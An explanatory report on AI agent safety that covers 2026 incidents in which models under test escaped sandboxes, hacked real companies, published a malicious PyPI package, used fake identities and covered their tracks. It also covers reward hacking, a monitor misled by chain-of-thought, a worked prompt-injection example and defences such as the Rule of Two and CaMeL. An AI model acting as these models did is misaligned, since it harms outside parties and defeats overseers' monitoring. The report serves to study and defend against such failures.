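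The defender said the argument would be very different if WebGPT made up more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's work. The critic thought 1% was a more reasonable starting estimate, partly because the project used an estimated 4–5% of OpenAI's research staff. These were guesses, but they show why people who agreed about the Wikipedia example could disagree about the project. The lessons were worth a tiny risk, but they might not be worth speeding up a dangerous line of research.

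### What evidence would favour each side?

The critics' case would be stronger if models trained on live websites learned to cause side effects that nobody asked for, especially ones they could not have caused offline. It would also be stronger if companies kept giving more capable models wider access without demanding better evidence of safety, which would suggest that they were still following WebGPT's precedent for granting access but had dropped the caution that came with it.

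The defenders' case would be stronger if developers noticed tricks in weak models and fixed the causes before training stronger ones. It would also be stronger if isolated models did just as much harm through a company's internal systems, or if developers made up for missing tools by building more capable models.

An escape from a sandbox would be harder to interpret. It would support the defenders' claim that isolation is unreliable, though a more secure sandbox might have held. It could also support the critics' fear that training agents produces models that work around obstacles. A company's decision to withdraw live access would be ambiguous too. The critics might have been right from the start, or the company might be following WebGPT's principle by asking for stronger evidence as its models improved. The way to tell is to find out whether the company acted on a test result or only after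 its models had reached someone else's computers.

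## What happened when models under test reached real systems in 2026?

During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside systems during testing. Some broke out of an isolated environment, some were online because the test was misconfigured, and some misused access that testers had deliberately given them. A stronger sandbox can stop a breakout, but it doesn't block connections that testers have allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic removed live internet access after their models had reached other people's computers.

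Most of the serious cases happened in cybersecurity tests. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a made-up target and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released products to see what the model can do without them.

### The breakout at OpenAI

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

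According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models were supposed to solve cybersecurity problems in a sandbox with no internet access. For one problem, they looked for existing solutions instead. They left the sandbox, got onto the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. They hacked other companies and compromised the data of a further company's customer. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. The damage seems to have been limited, but the models were loose for several days before OpenAI realised.

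### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. On 23 July, Anthropic began the search and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompts told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

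In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get into that company's database.

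When an internal research model could not reach its target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the application as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The July search had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access, but found nothing else as severe.

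Meta's case had a similar cause. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company's setup error connected the model to the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected.

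### Access that the testers had allowed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, deliberately connected its tests to the internet so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. In July it ran one capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

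In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had left behind.

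AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The fake identities make this case more worrying in one respect than Anthropic's four cases, in which the company found no attempt to conceal anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described a set of milder cases, most of them unrelated to hacking exercises. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip claiming that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

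Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several others. Haiku 4.5 submitted another form several times although a tester had asked it to stop before the final step, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. After a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Mythos Preview finished the calculation by running commands on the university's server. Mythos 5 twice obtained data that a public agency charges for, once while helping an Anthropic researcher with ordinary work.

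Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair. But these cases are closer to what customers use agents for, and they are the kind of side effects WebGPT was designed to avoid.

| Case | Did the testers intend internet access? | When it happened | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | No | January | About seven months |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | No | From April | Up to about three months |
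| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | No | July | Several days |
| AISI's cybersecurity test | Yes | 25–28 July | About three days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Yes | 18 July | About ten weeks |

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour, but they were monitoring the network in general, not the test itself. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two victims it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Large, noisy attacks were discovered in days but quiet ones took months, so others may still be undiscovered. Philadelphia's police department called the delay in its case "unacceptable".

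### Did the models mistake the internet for a simulation?

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were told to attack a target and falsely told that it wasn't real. Realistic details would not necessarily have shown them otherwise, since cybersecurity exercises often include such details. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) that it was in a simulation.

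By September the company had changed its mind. It had taken the model's word for what the model believed, and it now thought that Mythos 5 had discounted good evidence that its surroundings were real. It based this on several experiments:

- Researchers restarted the model partway through the job and edited what it saw to make the real internet more obvious. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
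- They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same results without the rest of the job. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.
- They asked the model about the harm afterwards. It admitted more when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Anthropic calls the first problem biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It calls the second recklessness, meaning that a model is willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Opus 4.7 was reckless without being confused about whether its target was real. It recognised that the target was a real company but assumed, almost without checking, that attacking it was part of the exercise.

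The reanalysis also cast doubt on the most hopeful finding from July, Anthropic's observation that its newest model was the one that stopped by itself. When researchers reran that job from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less strikingly.

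None of this proves what the model believed, and Anthropic describes its evidence from inside the model as weak. The model's reasoning did mislead one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried it on the PyPI transcript, the monitor concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated, and it missed the attack. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it.

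### The reward-hacking diagnosis

Anthropic suspects that part of the trouble began in training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company argued that defective training tasks cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour. Some of these tasks let a model cheat, and others are impossible to complete honestly. A model that learns to cheat on them may also cheat on other work.

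The company had seen signs of this months earlier. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer and earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks and other faults. Some faulty environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

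To find out how training on such tasks affects a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments where it knew models could cheat, then tested it in simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not behave nearly as badly.

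The experiment shows that training with a high concentration of reward hacking can make a model reckless, but not that the smaller number of flawed tasks in ordinary training caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking therefore explains the recklessness better than it explains the poor judgement about what was real.

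The tests fit the diagnosis fairly well. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. Many of the cases Anthropic reported in October also began with unclear or impossible tasks. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Pauses and disconnection

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It did so because of the hacking and because of early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold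 for cybersecurity.

The company also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they have to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

A month later OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it did so because a research model had gained limited internet access. On 23 October it announced that frontier training would use the "offline world" of stored web pages.

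Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It then asked its testing partners to keep such tests offline by default, to verify this before every evaluation, and to confirm that each challenge has a solution. It also asked them to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the second becomes false and can lead a model to conclude that whatever it reaches must be fake.

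On 9 October, Anthropic extended the restriction from cybersecurity and other high-risk tests to all its internal evaluations. It will restore live access once it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour, though Anthropic itself decides what counts as reliable. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would stop a new one.

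AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter network controls and live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Internet access is no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests, and staff have to justify it each time.

### What working offline costs

OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra had yet to move to the new environments.

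Taking tests offline also makes them less realistic. A criminal with a capable model would have internet access, so an offline test may underestimate what the model could help that person do. Public benchmarks of web search run on live websites by default. Anthropic has dropped some of these and taken others offline, which will make its results harder to compare with other companies'. Stored pages work for looking up facts, but testing how a model orders train tickets offline requires somebody to build an imitation of the booking site.

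Simulation can replace some of what is lost. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in scenarios where another language model made up the result of every action, so nothing could reach a real person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted attacks outside the scope of its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

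The difficulty is that a model in such a test may be right when it says its surroundings are fake. Anthropic encountered this when it rebuilt the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says this. They are probably right, since Mythos 5 made the same claim while it was on the real internet.

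Training offline might even encourage the excuse. A model that learns to browse on stored pages gets a lot of practice in which its actions affect nobody before customers connect it to the live web. Anthropic is expanding its alignment training to cover web search and computer use, which may help.

An offline environment is not completely cut off either. Anthropic's rules for partners allow one outside connection, to the model's own API, and some tests need other services. The sandbox that OpenAI's models left in July was also supposed to be isolated. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, expects it will take years to make computers secure enough to contain such models, and that more will escape unless companies slow down. AISI (2026) has set itself the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

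Outsiders have so far had to rely mostly on what the testers chose to publish, and Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows how incomplete a first account can be. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to assess its models' behaviour, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic discovered the January incident while collecting those transcripts, so the arrangement helped even before METR had reported anything.

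A company that disconnects its models when others don't puts itself at a disadvantage. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. An agreement to slow development would need a way to check that everyone was keeping to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for tools to coordinate the pace across companies and countries, and Anthropic wants a mechanism that others can verify.

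### Which side was right in 2022?

Critics of WebGPT feared that companies would keep widening access without asking for better evidence of safety, and AISI's experience supports their concern. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". WebGPT's researchers had proposed requiring stronger evidence of safety for more capable models, but testers kept granting access out of habit.

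The critics were also right that people would be unable to supervise everything an agent does online. Their prediction that the danger would come from reinforcement learning on the live web has less support. Anthropic's evidence points instead to training tasks that reward cheating, which a model can learn without visiting a real website. Offline training protects outsiders during that training, but it won't remove a habit of cheating.

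WebGPT's defenders said that isolation was unreliable and that a capable model could do damage through its developer's own systems. OpenAI's models showed both in a single incident. Jacob Hilton had hoped that weaker models would give warnings while doing little harm. That partly came true in February, when Anthropic caught Mythos Preview gaming its rewards and rolled the training back, but the warning did not prevent what Mythos 5 did later.

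Hilton's "bright line" at tasks that require real-world side effects has held up less well. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises, the flag was on a made-up company's computer, so the task required no real-world side effects, but the models caused them anyway. A safer line would depend on what the model can reach, regardless of what the task requires.

The two sides had also disagreed about whether there would be a useful period in which models could do serious harm online but couldn't get online by themselves. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, which suggests that its models were still in that period. OpenAI's models, tested the same summer, could already leave a sandbox meant to contain them.

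## How can text from outside take over a model that uses tools?

An outsider can steer an agent by putting text where the agent will read it. The models that got into other people's systems in 2026 did so without any such steering. A stronger sandbox does little to prevent it, because an assistant that handles someone's email has to deal with real messages and real people to be useful.

### How a web page can pass for an instruction

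A tool call is a short structured request. To send an email, for example, the model writes the tool's name, an address, a subject and a message. The scaffold runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The context also contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. After a few steps, it is one long document written by several people, including some whom neither the developer nor the user knows.

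The scaffold marks where each part of the input begins, and developers train models to give a user's words more authority than a web page's. But this is only a learned habit, and nothing in the software enforces it. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this weakness. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up in a single sequence of tokens, and models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. He named the attack after SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into, say, a website's search box and the site runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for untrusted text.

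Suppose Ewan emails his friend Isla to ask when Saturday's boat trip leaves. Isla tells her assistant to find his email, look up the time on the boat company's website and reply to him. Her mailbox also contains a scan of her passport.

1. The model requests a search of the mailbox, and the scaffold returns Ewan's email.
2. The model requests the timetable page. The scaffold returns its text, which says that the boat leaves at 10:40. It also includes a line in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to forward the customer's passport scan to a certain address to confirm the booking.
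3. If the model ignores that line, it simply replies to Ewan. If it treats the line as part of the job, it requests the scan and then requests an email to the stranger's address.
4. The scaffold runs both requests, because Isla has given the assistant permission to read and send mail.
5. The model replies to Ewan and tells Isla that it has finished.

The attacker never broke into Isla's computer, and every request used a permission she had granted. The attack could also arrive by email, so removing the assistant's browser would not be enough to prevent it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same message can go to a thousand inboxes. Injected text can also persist in an agent's memory, and it can do more damage if the agent runs code.

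Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated many versions of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one, they hid a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. The instruction made a search assistant built on GPT-4 look up a nonsense code, and the search result contained the rest of the attack. In another, they encoded the instruction as a string of letters and digits, which a filter looking for suspicious phrases would probably have missed. The model decoded the instruction and followed it. They also hid an instruction in an image.

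Real products soon had the same problem. Willison lists attacks on ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard that November, Slack in August 2024 and OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, among many others. The companies fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave, so that the attacker received nothing even if the model still followed the attacker's instructions.

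### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Those fixes worked because stealing data this way requires three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker might control, and a way to send information out. Isla's assistant has all three, as did GitHub's official connector for AI agents in 2025. A stranger could post instructions in a public project, and an agent that followed them could read the user's private projects and publish what it found.

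Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working by itself should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them. If a job needs all three properties, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or some other reliable check.

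Isla could remove property A by letting the assistant read only mail from people she trusts and blocking its access to the open web. The hidden line would then not reach the model directly. But the assistant couldn't look up the sailing time, and Isla would have to deal with strangers' emails herself. She would also be relying on her friends not to pass on poisoned text, and Ewan might copy it from the boat company's page into an email without noticing.

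She could remove B by keeping the assistant out of her mailbox and giving it a browser that isn't logged in to anything. Even if a page contained instructions to send her passport scan, the assistant would have no scan to send. It could still find the sailing time, but it couldn't read Ewan's question or look anything up in her old bookings.

Removing C would let the assistant read everything and draft the reply, while Isla pressed "send". If the model followed the hidden line, she would see a draft to an unknown address with her passport attached. However, the assistant couldn't answer mail while she slept. It is also hard to block every way that data can leave. Willison points out that loading an image can leak data, because the agent can write the passport number into the web address it requests. A link that Isla clicks can leak it the same way. The travel assistant in Meta's example therefore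 can't visit web addresses that it has constructed itself.

An agent can also change properties partway through a job. In one of Meta's examples, it starts on the open web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any hostile text from the web is still in its context.

WebGPT roughly followed this rule four years before Meta published it. It read the open web, but had no private data and could only search and follow links. The rule is a sensible default for consumer products too, though it has gaps. It is meant to stop attackers, and Meta says it doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes. An agent that can browse and submit forms but holds nothing private satisfies the rule, and could still send a false tip to the police, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Hidden text could also make Isla's assistant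 tell her the wrong sailing time.

The rule is also hard to apply when users choose their own tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, lets Isla add a mail tool from one company and a browser from another. Each may be safe by itself, and both companies may be unaware that she has assembled the trifecta.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Published success rates for these attacks vary widely, depending on the number of attempts, the agent's setting and whether the attacker can adapt. In November 2025, the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack had a 4.7% chance of getting past Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had higher rates, up to 92%.

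The setting made a bigger difference for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, it resisted all 200 attempts, VentureBeat reported. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

Public competitions are a useful test because people can invent new attacks as they go. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Its 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, as in the last step of Isla's example. Every model failed against some of the attacks.

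Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks from its competitions that work against many models. The first two rows of the table give results from this benchmark, and the others come from further tests in Anthropic's system card. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. Both companies published their cards in September 2026.

| Setting | Model | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks |
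|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, other tools and computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks | 15 | 1.0% |
| Coding, other tools and computer use | GPT-6 Astra | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | AI that had practised on the same scenarios against older Claude models | 200 | In 31 of 40 scenarios; 18 with an injection filter |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | A stronger version of that AI | 200 | In 38 of 40 scenarios; 36 with the filter |
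| Computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | AI that had practised on the test cases | 200 | In 2 of 14 scenarios, with or without the filter |
| Web browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks, first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | In 10 of 110 scenarios; none with all safeguards |

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had an attack success rate of 27.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. But results on a fixed set of attacks depend heavily on which attacks it includes. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Claude Opus 5's rate as 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model.

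The results against the practised attackers are much less reassuring. Anthropic considers these tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection with every failure. That argument is more convincing for an attack on one company than for a mass mailing, in which every inbox is another attempt. On the fixed benchmark, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If that rate held for a mass mailing, the attack would succeed in about one inbox in a thousand. An attacker who first tested the email on their own copy of the assistant could probably do better.

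One of Anthropic's other safeguards also seems to have made the coding results worse. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is almost immune. But the test does show that a precaution against misuse can leave users more exposed to prompt injection.

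Comparing companies is also difficult. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026 and found that the companies differed in what they tested and disclosed. Even on the same benchmark, Gray Swan's, Anthropic switched off its safeguards specific to prompt injection, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

### Training, filters and confirmation

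Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model that invents attacks for other models to practise against. OpenAI reports that in a replica of a Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. After training against GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own tests of hostile outside text, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

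This is a big improvement, and users don't have to give up any features for it. But OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, so the model may be especially good at resisting that attacker. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% after 15 attempts is better evidence of how Astra handles attacks from other sources.

Filters are a second line of defence. One Anthropic filter inspects the results of tool calls for injected instructions, and another checks the model's next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, now uses both by default in a setting called auto mode. In the browsing test, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, but one attack succeeded against the earlier Fable 5.

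The Decoder was probably too optimistic when it suggested in July that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers. Its evidence was that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In Anthropic's September version of the test, the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model and could not adjust them to the new safeguards. Many published defences have failed against attackers who could adapt. Willison is suspicious of filters that are claimed to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

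Asking the user is the oldest of these precautions, and it resembles the approval step that Shavit and colleagues recommended in 2023. OpenAI gives Astra a policy for when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated office jobs with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was already lower and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, while its data leaks did not fall.

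These tests measured general carefulness. The policy might work less well against an attacker, because a model that is following an injected instruction may also skip the question. The scaffold could enforce the rule instead, by sending nothing until the user clicks "approve". But Meta warns that people may approve things without reading them. If Isla has to check 40 drafts a day, she may not notice that one has her passport attached.

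### Keeping instructions and data apart

All these defences depend on a model or a person recognising that something is wrong. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is meant to limit the damage even when neither does. It keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do.

For Isla's request, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees Isla's request but not her mail or the web page. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find Ewan's latest email, open the boat company's timetable, extract Saturday's sailing time and send it to Ewan.
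2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the time, the interpreter gives the page to a second model that has no tools. This model reads the hidden line as well, but it can only return a value, such as "10:40".
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. The time came from a public website. The passport scan came from Isla's mailbox, and only she may see it.
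5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. It lets the sailing time go to Ewan, but it would block an email that sent the passport scan to a stranger.

The hidden line can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. If the program did try to send the passport scan, the policy should stop it. CaMeL is less able to keep Isla from missing the boat, because the page could still make the second model return the wrong time.

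*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper on using the design in businesses, compares it with other defences. Unlike a sandbox that permits outgoing email, CaMeL can distinguish a legitimate message from a plausible one that contains stolen data, because it checks where the contents of each message came from. It doesn't rely on recognising the wording of an attack, as many filters do, so it should cope better with new attacks. Developers can also use it without retraining the language model, which it treats as a black box.

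The follow-up paper, *Operationalizing CaMeL*, also finds weaknesses. Some features of Python make it hard to predict where information will go. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a private number is above a certain value, anyone who sees it stop learns that the number is above that value. The paper recommends replacing Python with a simpler language built for security.

The main drawback of the design is that the assistant can complete fewer jobs. If Isla says, "Do whatever Ewan asks in his email," an ordinary agent could read the email and get started, but CaMeL's planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in text that it must not see. The assistant would have to refuse or ask Isla to spell out what she wants. Somebody also has to write a security policy for every tool. If the policy is too loose, it lets data out, and if it refers every doubtful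 case to Isla, she is back to approving 40 messages a day.

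## What are the risks when a model writes and runs code?

Tegmark's rule "don't teach it to code" covers four risks. People may deploy faulty code written by a model. A model may do damage while running code. Criminals may use a model to write malware or break into computers. A model that can code may also speed up the development of more capable AI. Tegmark gave only the last as his reason, but faulty code and accidental damage are the risks ordinary businesses already face.

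### How OpenAI assessed Codex in 2021

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. A later version powered Copilot. The researchers gave Codex 164 short programming problems and checked its answers with unit tests, small programs that test whether code gives the right results. Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

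Running so much unchecked code was risky, because generated programs are often wrong and GitHub contains some malicious ones. OpenAI therefore built a sandbox to stop the programs from changing the host computer, stealing its data or staying on it after the test. Software called gVisor imitated the computer's resources so that the programs never touched the real ones. A firewall blocked every network connection except those the researchers needed to control the experiment.

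The paper also includes a hazard analysis, which lists over-reliance as one of the main risks, since code can look right without doing what the user wanted. Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, and this gap was wider in larger models. Chen and colleagues recommended that qualified people review the code before running it. They judged that Codex did not make malware much easier to develop. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) added that such models could speed up progress in dangerous technical fields.

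Copilot suggested a few lines for a programmer to accept or reject, but a coding agent can read and edit a whole project, run almost any command and test the result, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes. It often runs on the developer's own computer, using the developer's passwords and network connection. In "vibe coding", the user describes a program and leaves the rest to the agent. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that these users check whether the program works but rarely inspect the code, so many people no longer work the way OpenAI advised in 2021.

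### Code that works but isn't secure

Suppose a small boat company asks an agent for a web page where customers can look up a booking by its number. The agent's page works as requested, but anyone who types in a different number can read a stranger's details.

Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested Copilot in situations where a careless programmer could easily create a vulnerability. About 40% of its completions were vulnerable. This figure doesn't apply to Copilot's code in general, because they chose risky situations on purpose. They advised programmers to stay alert and to use security tools alongside Copilot. Later studies of people programming with AI help reached partly conflicting conclusions, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026).

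Newer benchmarks score function and security separately. *MACGen* (2026) describes two from 2025. CWEval has 119 tasks, each with some tests that check whether the code works and others that try to trigger a particular weakness. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a whole application and testers run expert-written attacks against it. Another benchmark, SecureVibeBench, draws its 105 tasks from real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best combination of agent and model on this benchmark produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

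Wu and colleagues ran the largest recent test of agents. They made 450 tasks from 150 known vulnerabilities by removing the code around each one at three scales: a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. The agents had to rewrite the missing code from instructions that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether an actual attack on it succeeded.

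Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the six agents' programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. The researchers then repeated the test on four other models with one extra sentence asking for secure code:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
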